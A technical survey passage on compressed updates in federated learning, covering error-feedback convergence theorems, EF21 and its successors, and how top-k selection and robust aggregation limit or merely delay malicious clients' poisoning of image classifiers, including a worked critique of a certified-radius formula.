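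The proof compares the real model with an imaginary one that has already received every update held in the memory. The imaginary model takes the same steps as in ordinary training, except that the machine computes each gradient at the real model. The two models differ by the contents of the memory, so the proof has to show that the memory stays small.

The memory stays bounded because selection removes a fixed share of whatever has built up. Suppose every gradient has length at most G. Each round adds at most sG to the memory's length, and selection then multiplies the total by at most √(1 − δ), which is less than 1 − δ/2. Once the length reaches 2sG/δ, a round removes at least as much as it adds, so the memory cannot grow past that point. The gradients at the two models can then differ by at most H × 2sG/δ. Squaring this gives the third term, apart from the factor 1 − δ.

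With a step size of 1/√(T + 1), the first two terms fall as 1/√T and the third as 1/T. The third becomes negligible in a long enough run, so Karimireddy and colleagues write that compression comes "for free". This is an advantage over random selection without memory. Stich and colleagues explain that scaling up k random coordinates to keep the message correct on average multiplies the variance by up to d/k, so training can need d/k times as many steps, which would cancel the whole communication saving.

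### Why the theorem does not explain real runs

SparseFed's smallest setting, k = 1,000 on a network with 6.57 million parameters, has a guaranteed δ of only 0.00015. In Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis, compressed training catches up with uncompressed training after about 1/δ² steps, which is 43 million here. Even with k = 50,000, 1/δ² is about 17,000, while the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 2,400 rounds.

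If anything, these figures are too optimistic. After 1/δ² steps, the third term has fallen to about 4H²G², which need not be small. It drops below the second term after roughly 64H²/δ⁴ steps. For k = 1,000, 1/δ⁴ is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Stich and colleagues' convex result has a similar problem. They state that compression stops mattering after about (d/k)√κ steps, where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, but the terms of their bound balance only after (d/k)²κ steps.

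The claim of "the same rate as ordinary training" therefore holds only for runs far longer than anyone performs. It also assumes that the machine eventually applies everything in the memory. With k = 1,000, most parameters never change during the run, so most of the memory is never applied.

A better explanation is that real updates are far from the worst case. If the sorted coordinates of an update to this network followed the power law with exponent 0.7 measured on ResNet-20, the top 1,000 would hold about 95% of the squared length, and 1/δ² would be 1.1 instead of 43 million. If the coordinates were normally distributed, 1/δ² would be about 170,000.

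The relevant δ is lower than 95%, however, because the server selects from the new update plus the memory, which holds what earlier selections left out. After the top 1,000 coordinates of the power curve are removed, the next 1,000 hold only about 25% of the remainder. Even with δ at 0.25, 1/δ² would be only 16.

Beznosikov and colleagues tested this explanation on small problems, namely random quadratic functions and two linear regressions. They replaced the worst-case δ in their single-machine theorem with the share that selection actually kept at each step. The predicted speed then nearly matched the real one for both top-5 and random selection. A similar test on a large network in federated training would be more useful, but it would have to measure the memory as well as the updates.

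### Top-k selection against a fixed threshold

In *Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization* (2021), Sahu, Dutta and colleagues argue that top-k selection uses communication poorly over a whole training run. It minimises the error at each step for a given k, but convergence depends on the squared length of the memory summed over all steps. When gradients are large early in training, top-k leaves a lot in the memory, so the next vector is even larger, and selection again removes only k of its coordinates.

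They instead use an older method, a fixed threshold λ. The client sends every coordinate whose absolute value is at least λ, so the number sent varies between rounds. They show that for a fixed sequence of vectors and a fixed total number of coordinates sent, some threshold gives the smallest possible total error. Real training does not follow a fixed sequence, because each selection changes the later gradients. No coordinate left in the memory can exceed the threshold, so the memory's norm stays below λ√d times the step size, however large the gradients become.

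Sahu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 using eight GPUs. Every run in the table used error memory except the first, which sent the full update.

| Selection | Average density | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.2% |
| Top-k | 1% | 94.1% |
| Top-k | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Threshold | 0.13% | 94.0% |
| Top-k | 0.06% | 91.1% |
| Threshold | 0.06% | 93.9% |

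At the lowest density, the top-k run built up a large memory in its first 1,200 steps, and the threshold run did not. The threshold's advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 reached 71.4% accuracy with a threshold at 0.35% density, 70.6% with top-k at 0.1% and 71.8% with top-k at 2%.

Sahu and colleagues also trained without memory. Threshold selection then fell short of 94.2% accuracy even at a density of about 5%, and top-k selection did worse. With memory, the threshold almost reached 94.2% at a density of 0.12%, so the client could send about forty times fewer coordinates. These 2021 experiments used eight data-centre machines that all took part in every step, and Sahu and colleagues only conjectured that thresholds would also help in federated learning. A threshold has a drawback for phones because it doesn't limit message size.

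### Clients with different data

Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem covers one machine, but it fits server-side selection reasonably well because the server can treat the average of the clients' gradients as one noisy gradient. Gorbunov, Kovalev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Linearly Converging Error Compensated SGD* that analyses of this kind either assume a limit on the size of stochastic gradients or cover only a single worker. Even a simple quadratic loss breaks such a limit, since its gradient grows without bound. Clipping enforces a limit, but the theorem also requires the stochastic gradients to average out to the true gradient, and clipped gradients no longer do.

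With client-side selection, differences between the clients' data weaken the convergence guarantees. For strongly convex losses, Beznosikov and colleagues prove that training with error memory converges with many clients, but their bound contains a term of order (d/k)D / T. Here D is the average squared length of the clients' gradients at the best shared model, which measures how much those gradients still conflict there. If one model minimizes every client's loss, as in the three-client example, D is zero and the term disappears; otherwise, compression slows even the last stage of training.

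For non-convex losses, Sahu and colleagues find that the compression term grows with 1/δ when clients have the same data and with 1/δ² when they do not. With k = 1,000 on the SparseFed network, the worst-case factor is about 6,600 in the first case and 43 million in the second. With threshold selection, the compression term is the same in both cases.

Federated clients also take several local steps before each upload, whereas the theorems above assume one gradient per round. After several steps, a client's update is no longer the gradient at the model it downloaded, and the models of clients with different data have diverged. Li and Li (2022), in *Analysis of Error Feedback in Federated Non-Convex Optimization with Biased Compression*, extend the theory to this case. When all n clients take part in every round and each takes K local steps, their bound after T rounds falls as 1/√(TKn), the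 same rate as without compression. The rate is unchanged if the server also compresses the download. Without memory, part of the error remains however long training lasts.

The result requires the number of rounds, T, to be at least about Kn times the ratio of the variance between clients to the variance within them, where K is the number of local steps and n is the number of clients. Li and Li's experiments ran for 100 rounds with 200 clients and ten local steps, a setting in which the result would require at least about 2,000 rounds if the two variances were equal.

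A more serious limitation is that Li and Li make an extra assumption: the average of the compressed updates stays close to the average of the full ones, with a squared error smaller than the squared length of the full average. In the first round of the three-client example, the error is 6.6 times too large, so the assumption excludes the kind of disagreement that made training diverge. Li and Li checked the assumption empirically and note that it holds automatically if compression comes after averaging, as in server-side selection.

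### EF21: sending changes in the gradient

Clients with different data have non-zero gradients even at the best shared model, so the messages they send never become small, and neither do the errors from compressing them. *EF21* (Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin, 2021) avoids this by having each client keep an estimate of its own gradient and compress the difference between the two, which does shrink. The server keeps the average of all the estimates.

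1. The server moves the model using its average estimate and sends out the result.
2. Each client computes its gradient at the new model and subtracts its estimate.
3. It sends the top k coordinates of the difference.
4. The client adds these coordinates to its estimate, and the server adds their average to its own.

As training converges, the gradients stop changing and the differences approach zero. In the three-client example, the first estimates contain only the −5.5t entries, so the first step still goes in the wrong direction. The next two messages fill in the missing 4.5t entries. If the steps are small, the third step is almost the same as in uncompressed training.

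The EF21 convergence theorem holds without limits on gradient size or similarity between clients. Its bound on the squared gradient falls as 1/T, whereas the best earlier bound for error memory in this setting fell as 1/T^(2/3). In logistic regression tests with 20 clients and k = 1, ordinary error memory stopped improving in accuracy while EF21 continued to improve.

In the worst case, EF21 must use a step about 2d/k times smaller than uncompressed gradient descent, so it needs about 2d/k times as many rounds. This is much better than a factor of (d/k)², but each message carries only d/k times fewer values, so the theorem does not guarantee any saving in total traffic. *Error Feedback Shines when Features are Rare* (2023) claims the first proof that an error-feedback method can beat uncompressed gradient descent on total communication. The proof applies to sparse problems, where each feature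 of the data matters to few clients, and it is not clear that deep networks fit that description.

*Error Feedback Reloaded* (Richtárik, Gasanov and Burlachenko, 2024) increases the permitted step size by replacing the quadratic mean of the clients' smoothness constants (H for each client's own loss) in the original theorem with the ordinary mean. A single client with a large constant can dominate the quadratic mean. If 99 clients have a constant of 1 and one has 100, the quadratic mean is about 10 and the ordinary mean is about 2, so the step can be about five times larger.

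### Clients that rarely return

EF21's main theorem assumes that every client computes its full gradient in every round. *EF21 with Bells & Whistles* (Fatkhullin, Sokolov and colleagues, 2021) extended it to small batches, momentum and partial participation. In the version in *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025), the server draws a random subset of clients each round and keeps the other clients' last estimates in its average. This is reasonable for a hospital that misses a week, but a phone that takes part only once would leave a single sparse, increasingly outdated estimate in every later step.

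Li and Li analysed a related problem with ordinary error memory. If m of n clients take part in each round, the contents of a client's memory are on average n/m rounds old when it next uses them. The bound worsens by a factor of √(n/m), so reaching the same guarantee takes n/m times as many rounds. For a server that draws 1,000 phones a round from ten million, n/m is 10,000. A phone would wait 10,000 rounds on average between appearances, five times the length of a 2,000-round run, and about nine tenths of the leftovers stored on phones during that run would never be sent.

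The experiments that support client-side memory tested it under much easier conditions. Li and Li cut communication by more than a factor of 100 on two simple image datasets without losing accuracy, although each client had pictures from at most two classes. But they had only 200 clients, and 20 or 100 took part in each round, so even with 20, a client took part every ten rounds on average. Such frequent participation is closer to cross-silo training than to training on phones.

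Later work has improved error memory, but clients still need to return. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) lists several successors to EF21, including EControl (2024) and EFSkip (2025). *FedSparQ* (2025) gives each client a threshold that adapts to the size of its updates, but the client still stores what it leaves out. In *SA-PEF*, Redie, Arablouei and Werner (2026) address slow progress in early rounds, when memories built from different data no longer match the current gradients. Their method combines partial error memory with a correction that applies part of the stored error early. They prove convergence when clients hold different data and only some participate in each round, but with a fixed local step size the error falls only to a floor set by the noise and the differences between clients.

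*Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that error memory needs a buffer as large as the whole model on every client, so compression partly replaces a communication problem with a memory problem.

Server-side selection needs only one such buffer, kept on the server, which takes part in every round. Infrequent client participation then mainly adds noise, because each round's average comes from a small, changing sample of clients.

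## The proof that top-k selection limits a malicious client

A few lines of arithmetic prove that clipping and server-side selection together limit how many parameters an attacker can affect in a single round. It is much harder to limit the damage to the final model, because a small change in one round alters every honest update that follows.

### The limit in one round

Suppose n clients take part in a round, a of them are malicious, and the server clips every update to length L. The malicious updates sum to a vector of length at most aL, so their part of the average has length at most aL/n. Let τ be the smallest absolute value among the k coordinates that the server applies.

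If the honest clients leave a coordinate at zero and the error memory holds nothing for it, the attackers must supply all of τ themselves. Doing this for m coordinates takes a squared length of at least mτ². Therefore mτ² ≤ (aL/n)², or

m ≤ (aL / (nτ))².

With a = 2, n = 100, L = 5 and τ = 0.01, the attackers' part of the average has length at most 0.1, and they can force at most (0.1 / 0.01)² = 100 coordinates into the model. Without selection, they could spread the same length over all 6,568,640 parameters of the ResNet9 and change each by about 0.00004. With selection, none of those changes would be applied in that round. The largest sum of absolute changes the attackers can make to unused parameters falls from about 256 to 1.

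The limit applies only to coordinates that the honest clients leave at zero. If the honest average for a coordinate is already 0.009, the attackers need to add only 0.001 to reach the threshold, and their budget would be enough for 10,000 such coordinates, although nine tenths of each change would come from the honest clients. Attackers can also push coordinates that are already well above the threshold, where selection does not restrict them.

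Like clipping, the one-round limit weakens late in training if L is fixed. Once honest updates have shrunk enough that τ is 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 10,000 coordinates with L = 5. The server applies only 5,000 in a typical SparseFed run, so the limit no longer has any effect.

Without clipping, neither L nor m has an upper bound. Suppose the largest honest coordinate in the average is 0.1. Two attackers who each send an update of length 354, spread evenly over 5,000 coordinates, can match that value in all 5,000, and with slightly longer updates they take all 5,000 top-k places. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard attack of this kind, model replacement, in which the attacker trains a model with a backdoor and scales up its update until averaging replaces the global model with the attacker's.

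### From one round to a whole run

Panda and colleagues tried to prove a limit on how much an attacker can change the final model. They compared two training runs that start from the same model and use the same data in the same rounds, with an attacker present in only one. They measured the distance between the two models as the sum of the absolute differences between their parameters (the ℓ1 distance). A certified radius is an upper bound on this distance at the end of training, whatever the attacker does within its budget, so a smaller radius is better.

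The proof uses three quantities.

- The corruption ρ limits the attacker's budget. In each round, the attacker may add any vector to the averaged update as long as its absolute values sum to at most ρ.
- The coordinatewise Lipschitz constant c limits how strongly honest updates react to a changed model. If two models are a distance r apart, the honest updates computed from them differ by at most cr in any one coordinate.
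- The sparsification error γ limits what selection does to an update. A method is (k, γ)-sparse if it changes at most k parameters per round and the applied update differs from the averaged one by at most γ, again in the sum of absolute values.

Suppose the attacked and clean models are a distance r apart before a round. The honest clients in the attacked run train from a different model, so each coordinate of their average update can differ by up to cr from the clean run. Without selection, all d coordinates can differ, and the total difference can reach dcr. The server multiplies the average update by the learning rate λ and adds it to the model, so the distance can grow by a factor of 1 + dcλ in one round even if the attacker does nothing further.

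With selection, the server changes only k parameters in each run. The two runs may select different parameters, so at most 2k can move differently. In the growth factor, w = min(d, 2k) therefore replaces d. For the ResNet9 with k = 5,000, this reduces the number from 6.57 million to 10,000.

Selection also introduces a new error. Two almost identical averages can have different top-k coordinates, in which case the server applies a value in one run and withholds it in the other. Each run's applied update is within γ of its average, so this adds at most 2γ to the difference. Together, these steps give a recursion for the largest possible distance after round t:

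rₜ = (1 + wcλₜ) rₜ₋₁ + λₜ (ρ + 2γ), starting from r₀ = 0.

Without selection, w = d and γ = 0. Selection therefore loosens the bound on one round's error from ρ to ρ + 2γ, but tightens the bound on that error's spread. Panda and colleagues acknowledge both effects and say that limiting the spread is the purpose of sparsity.

How much worse the first part becomes depends on ρ and γ. Clipping limits the Euclidean length of an update, but ρ is a sum of absolute values, which can be up to √d times the length, or about 2,563 times for this network. A contribution of length 0.1 has an absolute sum of 0.1 if it is all in one coordinate and 256 if it is spread evenly over all of them, and the proof must allow for the larger sum.

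For SparseFed with error memory, Panda and colleagues prove that

γ = 2L√d × ω / (1 − ω)

is large enough, where ω is the share of the absolute sum that selection leaves behind. This share can be large even when selection keeps nearly all of the squared length. On the power-law curve with exponent 0.7, the top 5,000 of 6.57 million coordinates hold about 97% of the squared length but only 11% of the absolute sum. With ω = 0.89 and L = 5, 2γ is about 420,000, some 1,600 times the ρ of 256. Even this is optimistic, because the error memory makes the share left behind larger.

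The table applies the recursion to these numbers with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and c = 1/4, a value Panda and colleagues derived for a one-layer network.

| Rounds | Largest distance without selection | Largest distance with k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 42,000 |
| 2 | 4.2 million | 10.5 million |
| 3 | 690 billion | 2.6 billion |

The bound with selection is worse for the first two rounds and better from the third onwards. After that the gap widens by a factor of about 650 per round.

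The proof does not use the one-round limit on coordinates. It counts the attacker's whole budget ρ in every round, as if selection never blocked any of it, so selection improves the bound only by reducing the honest clients' reaction. When there is no attack (ρ = 0), the two runs are identical and the distance between them is zero, but the recursion still adds 2γ each round. With the numbers above, removing the attackers would lower the radius by less than a tenth of a percent.

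### The error in the closed form

Panda and colleagues also state the radius as a single formula. In the version they released in December 2021, it is

R = Λ (1 + wc)^Λ (ρ + 2γ),

where Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds. This formula does not follow from the recursion, and it is false for ordinary learning rates.

The proof replaces each growth factor 1 + wcλ, where λ is the learning rate, with (1 + wc)^λ, citing Bernoulli's inequality. Under that inequality, (1 + x)^p is at least 1 + px when p is 1 or more, but at most 1 + px when p is between 0 and 1. Here λ takes the place of p, so the replacement is valid only for learning rates of at least 1. With wc = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the true factor is 11 and the replacement is 1.59.

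A model with a single parameter θ is enough to break the formula. Let the honest gradient be −100θ, so that c = 100, and start at θ = 0. There is only one coordinate to select, so w = 1 and γ = 0. Without an attack, the gradient is zero and the model never moves. Now let an attacker add ρ to the update in each of ten rounds, always with the same sign, at a learning rate of 0.1. In every round, the drift grows 11-fold and increases by another 0.1ρ:

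- after one round it is 0.1ρ
- after two rounds, 1.2ρ
- after three, 13.3ρ
- after four, 146.4ρ
- after ten, about 260 million ρ.

The learning rates add up to 1, so the formula gives an upper bound of 101ρ on the drift after ten rounds, but the true drift exceeds 101ρ in the fourth round.

The recursion is sound and gives the exact answer in this example. Since 1 + x never exceeds e^x, it also gives a correct closed-form upper bound on the radius, Λe^(wcΛ)(ρ + 2γ). This bound is much larger than the printed formula because w appears in the exponent. Panda and colleagues' pseudocode computes the radius round by round, so it avoids the mistake, but it adds γ in each round where the proof requires 2γ.

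### How large the bound is

In the CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate λ rose steadily from 0 to 0.2 and then fell back. With k = 5,000 and c = 1/4, wc is 2,500, so the growth factor 1 + wcλ ranges from 1 to 501. Its base-10 logarithm averages 2.27, so the recursion allows an early error to grow by a factor of about 10^5,450 over the 2,400 rounds. Without selection, the average logarithm is 5.08 and the factor is about 10^12,200.

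The incorrect printed formula gives growth with selection of about 10^816, which is too low by more than 4,600 orders of magnitude. The corrected closed form gives about 10^260,000, a valid bound but a much looser one than the recursion gives.

These bounds are too large to restrict an attacker. The largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about 3.4 × 10^38, so no two models of this size stored in that format can be more than about 10^46 apart. Panda and colleagues present the distances they measured in simulation, which were in the tens of thousands, as verification of the theory, but any two models would have satisfied bounds this large.

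Reducing k does not make the bound useful. Even if the server changed only one parameter per round, w would be 2 and the growth factor would still be about 10^50. The factor is this large because the proof assumes a worst case in which every selected coordinate reacts to every change as strongly as the most sensitive coordinate could, always in the harmful direction, for 2,400 consecutive rounds.

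The constant c is also doubtful. In a one-layer classifier with inputs between 0 and 1, a unit change in one parameter alters the gradient of another by at most 1/4, because the rate of change is the product of two inputs and two probabilities that add up to at most 1. A deep network multiplies the effects of many layers, so its constant could be far larger. With the common ReLU units, gradients jump when a unit switches on or off, so strictly speaking no finite c exists.

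Clipping alone gives a far smaller bound, with a much simpler proof. The average of clipped updates has length at most 5, and the learning rates in the CIFAR-10 run add up to 240. If we ignore momentum, as the proof for SparseFed also does, a run without selection can move the model at most 5 × 240 = 1,200 from its starting point. An attacked run and a clean run therefore end at most 2,400 apart in Euclidean distance, or 6.2 million in ℓ1 distance. This ℓ1 bound averages about 0.9 per parameter, which is still too large to guarantee anything about the model's predictions.

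The same argument works with selection, but the error memory lets the server apply more in one round than the clients have just sent. With the proof's bound on the memory and the same ω of 0.89, the ℓ1 distance is at most about 56 million. By this calculation, selection makes the guarantee nine times worse, whereas by the recursion, selection improves it by thousands of orders of magnitude. Both comparisons are between upper limits, which are weak evidence of which method is safer when they are far from the true values. The theorem does suggest a plausible mechanism, in which an early disturbance has fewer parameters to spread through in each later round, but experiments are needed to show whether this matters in practice.

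A useful certificate would also have to cover the model's answers. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) shows how to derive such a guarantee from a bound on parameters. The method first finds an interval for each parameter that contains every value the attacker could cause, then bounds the worst behaviour of any model inside those intervals. If even the worst model answers a given question correctly, no permitted attack can change that answer. A radius of thousands of digits covers every possible model, including those that always give the attacker's answer, so bounding their worst behaviour would prove nothing.

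Xie and colleagues certify individual predictions instead. After each round, the server clips the whole model's parameters and adds random noise to them. At the end, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions for each test input. If the leading answer is far enough ahead, the method returns it with a certified radius; otherwise it abstains. The term has almost the opposite meaning here, since it is the size of the largest backdoor that provably leaves the prediction unchanged, so a larger radius is better. The guarantee covers attackers who all act in the same round, altering their training data and scaling up the resulting updates. It does not cover a client that sends an arbitrary update in every round, which SparseFed is meant to withstand.

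Another approach from the same year trains hundreds of separate models on random subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote, so a few malicious clients can corrupt only some of the models. Panda and colleagues object that this fails with very many clients, because a subset large enough to train a good model will almost certainly include an attacker. If 1% of clients are malicious, a subset of more than 68 clients is more likely than not to include one, and in their CIFAR-10 set-up 68 clients hold only 340 pictures.

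### Selection with error memory postpones an attack

The one-round limit assumed that the memory holds nothing for the attacker's coordinates, which is true only at the start of an attack. Suppose that in every round four honest clients send (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and one attacker sends (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5). All five updates have length 5, so clipping at that length changes none of them. The average is (3.2, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the server applies the top two coordinates.

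| Round | Coordinates 1, 2 and 6 before selection | Applied | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2, 2.4, 1 | 3.2 and 2.4 | 1 for coordinate 6 |
| 2 | 3.2, 2.4, 2 | 3.2 and 2.4 | 2 for coordinate 6 |
| 3 | 3.2, 2.4, 3 | 3.2 and 3 | 2.4 for coordinate 2 |
| 4 | 3.2, 4.8, 1 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 1 for coordinate 6 |

In the first round, the limit formula gives (1 / 2.4)² = 0.17, so the attacker cannot force even one coordinate into the model. In the third round, its coordinate enters the model at the full accumulated size of 3, the same amount plain averaging would have applied over three rounds. Selection delayed the attack without reducing it, and it also held back an honest coordinate for a round. The pattern repeats every three rounds.

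Papers on later defences often describe selection as removing harmful content. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024), for example, describes SparseFed as removing the parameters that matter less in the aggregated update. This is accurate for selection without memory, where the sixth parameter in the example would never change. With memory, the server permanently removes an attacker's contribution only if training ends before the coordinate becomes large enough to be selected.

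Attackers can reach more parameters by building up their changes over several rounds. In the earlier example with 100 clients, two attackers could force 100 unused coordinates per round, or 1,000 in ten rounds if they chose new ones each time. If they instead spread their 0.1 over the same 10,000 coordinates every round, each coordinate receives 0.001 per round and reaches the threshold of 0.01 after ten rounds. That makes ten times as many coordinates ready for selection, although the server needs at least two rounds to apply them all at 5,000 per round. The number of coordinates attackers can reach this way grows with the square of the number of rounds.

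This calculation favors the attackers because it holds the threshold fixed. Honest clients also leave small contributions in the memory, and the threshold rises as those build up, so an attacker has to wait longer or concentrate on fewer coordinates. The length of the delay depends on the attacker's strength relative to the other contributions waiting in the memory.

Momentum can shorten the delay. SparseFed keeps a running total for each coordinate, equal to 0.9 times the previous total plus the new average, and adds it to the memory. When the server applies a coordinate, it resets that coordinate's running total to zero. In the five-client example, the honest coordinates gain nothing from momentum because their totals are reset each time the server applies them. The attacker's coordinate has a running total of 1 in the first round and 1.9 in the second, so its memory reaches 2.9. This exceeds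 the honest coordinates' 2.4, so the server applies the attacker's 2.9 one round earlier than it would without momentum, although the attacker has contributed only 2. Panda and colleagues found momentum necessary for good accuracy but did not analyse its effect on robustness.

Honest updates cancel postponed poison only if they push the same coordinate in the opposite direction. Suppose the attacker in the example takes part once and leaves 1 in the memory. If the honest clients then contribute −0.05 to the average for that coordinate in each round, they cancel it in 20 rounds, before it reaches the model. If the attacker returns every round, the honest clients would have to contribute −1 each round to stop the memory from growing. Random variation in honest updates is not enough to cancel a steady attack. Fluctuations of about 0.01 per round typically add up to about 0.1 after 100 rounds,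 because most of them cancel one another. An attacker who adds 0.005 every round reaches 0.5 in the same time.

There is also no particular reason for honest clients' updates to counteract a malicious change while it is still in the memory, because clients compute their updates from the current model, which does not yet contain the change. Honest clients can start to correct it only after the server applies it, and only if it worsens the model's results on their training data. Their corrections must then pass through the same selection, and may also be held in the memory.

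## Theorems on compressed updates with robust aggregation

The SparseFed proof treats top-k selection as part of the defence. In other theoretical work, sparsification serves only to reduce traffic, and the defence is a robust aggregation rule such as the median or the trimmed mean. Without further changes, such a rule can fail on compressed updates even when all the honest clients agree.

### Why compression weakens a robust rule

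Suppose four honest clients all have the gradient (2, 2, 2, 2). Each sends one randomly chosen coordinate multiplied by 4, so that its message is correct on average. If they choose different coordinates, they send (8, 0, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8), and the average is (2, 2, 2, 2). Now a malicious client joins, and the server switches to the coordinate-wise median. Each coordinate has one 8, three zeros and whatever the attacker sends, so the median is always zero and the model does not change.

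A robust rule tolerates only as much deviation as honest clients show among themselves. The theory papers express this with a coefficient κ. If x̄ is the average of the honest messages, the rule must satisfy

‖output − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest clients).

If *a* of the *n* clients are malicious, the smallest possible κ is *a* / (*n* − 2*a*). This is about 0.01 when 1% of clients are malicious, 0.125 at 10% and 4.5 at 45%.

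Compression increases the right-hand side. If ten honest clients with identical gradients each send a random 1% of their coordinates, scaled up by 100, the average squared distance between a message and x̄ is about 89 times the squared length of the gradient. With one attacker, κ is at least 1/9, so the permitted error is at least about three times as long as the gradient. Plain averaging leaves a random error of about the same size, but that error changes direction every round and largely cancels, while an attacker can push in the same direction every round.

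*BROADCAST* (Zhu and Ling, 2021) analyses the effect of compression with and without attackers, for strongly convex losses. With plain averaging and no attackers, compression requires a smaller step size but does not raise the final error. With attackers and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages), compression noise also raises the final error. To reduce this error, the method compresses the difference between each gradient and a stored estimate, and reduces sampling noise by storing an old gradient for every training example. The main theorem requires compression that is correct on average, which excludes top-k.

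### Discarding the longest updates

The earliest of these results to cover top-k is in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019). Each client compresses its full gradient, and the server discards the fraction β of messages with the largest norms and averages the rest. β must be at least the fraction of clients that are malicious, so the operator needs an estimate of that fraction. To avoid being discarded, an attacker must send an update of ordinary norm, which can cancel only about one honest update.

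This reasoning depends on honest clients having similar gradients, and the theorem assumes that all their data come from the same distribution. The squared gradient then falls as 1/T over T rounds until it reaches a floor of order

d² × [(a/n)² / N + (1 − δ) / N + 1 / (nN)],

where N is the number of examples per client and δ is the share of squared length that compression is sure to keep. The first term comes from attackers, the second from compression and the third from having limited data. At low density the second term is close to 1/N. With 1% of clients malicious, it is about 10,000 times the first, so compression does raise the floor in this theorem.

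The theorem also limits the combined amount of compression and number of attackers the method can handle. If attackers may ignore the compression rule, δ must exceed roughly eight times the malicious share of clients. For top-k, the guaranteed δ is k/d, so at SparseFed's density of 0.76%, fewer than one client in a thousand may be malicious. If selection actually kept 97% of the update's squared length, the same condition would allow about 17% of clients to be malicious.

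Ghosh and colleagues also analysed a version with error memory on each client. The theorem's condition allows about 10% malicious clients at any density, but the floor contains a term proportional to (1 − δ)/δ that does not shrink as clients gain more data. At a density of 0.76% with 1% malicious clients, this term is about 1.4 times the largest squared gradient the theorem allows, before division by an unspecified constant. The worst-case bound is therefore not useful at that density, although error memory improved results in their experiments.

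### Compressing changes instead of gradients

In EF21, each client compresses the change in its gradient. This suits robust aggregation better because the compression error shrinks as training converges. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska et al., 2024) builds on this idea with Byz-EF21. The server keeps a copy of every client's gradient estimate and combines the copies with a robust rule instead of averaging them. As the estimates approach the true gradients, it becomes harder for attackers to disguise malicious updates as compression error.

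The theorem limits how much clients' data can differ. In the simplest form of the assumption, the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most ζ² at every model. The squared gradient then falls as 1/T to a floor of order (κ + √κ)ζ². When attackers are few, the √κ term raises this floor considerably. With κ = 0.01, ζ² is multiplied by 0.11 instead of 0.01. Reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of (1 + √κ) / (δε²) rounds. A second version, Byz-EF21-BC, also compresses the download, which divides this bound by a second δ. If δ is 0.01 in both directions, the two together multiply the bound on rounds by 10,000.

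Rammal and colleagues also found a flaw in Byz-VR-MARINA, an earlier method for unbiased compression. Its clients add their compressed changes to the server's last aggregate, which includes the attackers' contributions and so partly corrupts honest clients' estimates. Having each client add changes to its own estimate instead removes a factor of 1/p from the error floor, where p is the probability that clients send uncompressed gradients in a given round. At a density of 1%, the usual choice of p is at most 1/100, so the factor is at least 100. Their other new method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, also avoids this factor and does not require uncompressed rounds.

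Byz-EF21 requires every client to compute its gradient over all its data each round. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement with momentum. Each client keeps a momentum vector v and an estimate g, and the server keeps a copy of g.

1. The client computes a gradient on a small batch and sets v to (1 − η)v + η × gradient, where η is a small number.
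2. It sends the top k coordinates of v − g.
3. The client and the server both add these coordinates to g.
4. The server applies a robust rule to all the estimates and moves the model.

The proof splits the error of the aggregate into compression error, the gap between momentum and true gradient, and the differences between clients' data. A small step size and a small η control the first two, but the third remains and leaves an error floor of 18κζ², without the square root. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁴, and its leading term does not depend on the density, so the relative effect of compression on the number of rounds becomes negligible as ε shrinks, as it did for ordinary error memory.

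*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) smooths the momentum a second time before compressing it, which roughly halves the momentum's variance when η is small. The method, Byz-DM21, still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, computes each batch's gradient at both the old and the new model and uses the difference to correct the momentum. It needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, so halving ε takes eight times as many rounds instead of sixteen. However, the variant doubles the gradient computation and requires the loss to be smooth for each individual example.

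The proved floor for both methods is 32κζ². This is lower than Byz-EF21's floor when κ is small, but the constant is larger than the 18 that Liu and colleagues proved. The second momentum speeds up training, but the theorem does not show that it improves robustness to attackers.

These bounds can be much more pessimistic than actual results. Liu and colleagues trained on FEMNIST at 10% density with 9 of 20 clients malicious, and accuracy was 70% to 78% under four attacks, compared with about 80% without an attack. For that share of attackers, κ is at least 4.5, so the theorem's floor is at least 81ζ². Each client held about 2,000 images, which probably made honest gradients far more alike than they would be on phones with a handful of pictures each.

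### RoSDHB: one random mask for every client

In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) prevent most of the disagreement by having all clients send the same coordinates. They first released their method, RoSDHB, in August 2025. Each round has five steps.

1. The server picks k of the d coordinates at random and sends this mask with the model. A shared random seed makes the cost of sending the mask negligible.
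2. Each client computes its full gradient and returns the k values.
3. The server multiplies the values by d/k and fills the other coordinates with zeros.
4. For each client separately, it updates a momentum vector: m = βm + (1 − β) × the rescaled gradient.
5. It applies a robust rule to the momentum vectors and moves the model.

In the five-client example, if the mask contains the second coordinate, every honest client sends (0, 8, 0, 0). The median for that coordinate is 8, whatever the attacker sends.

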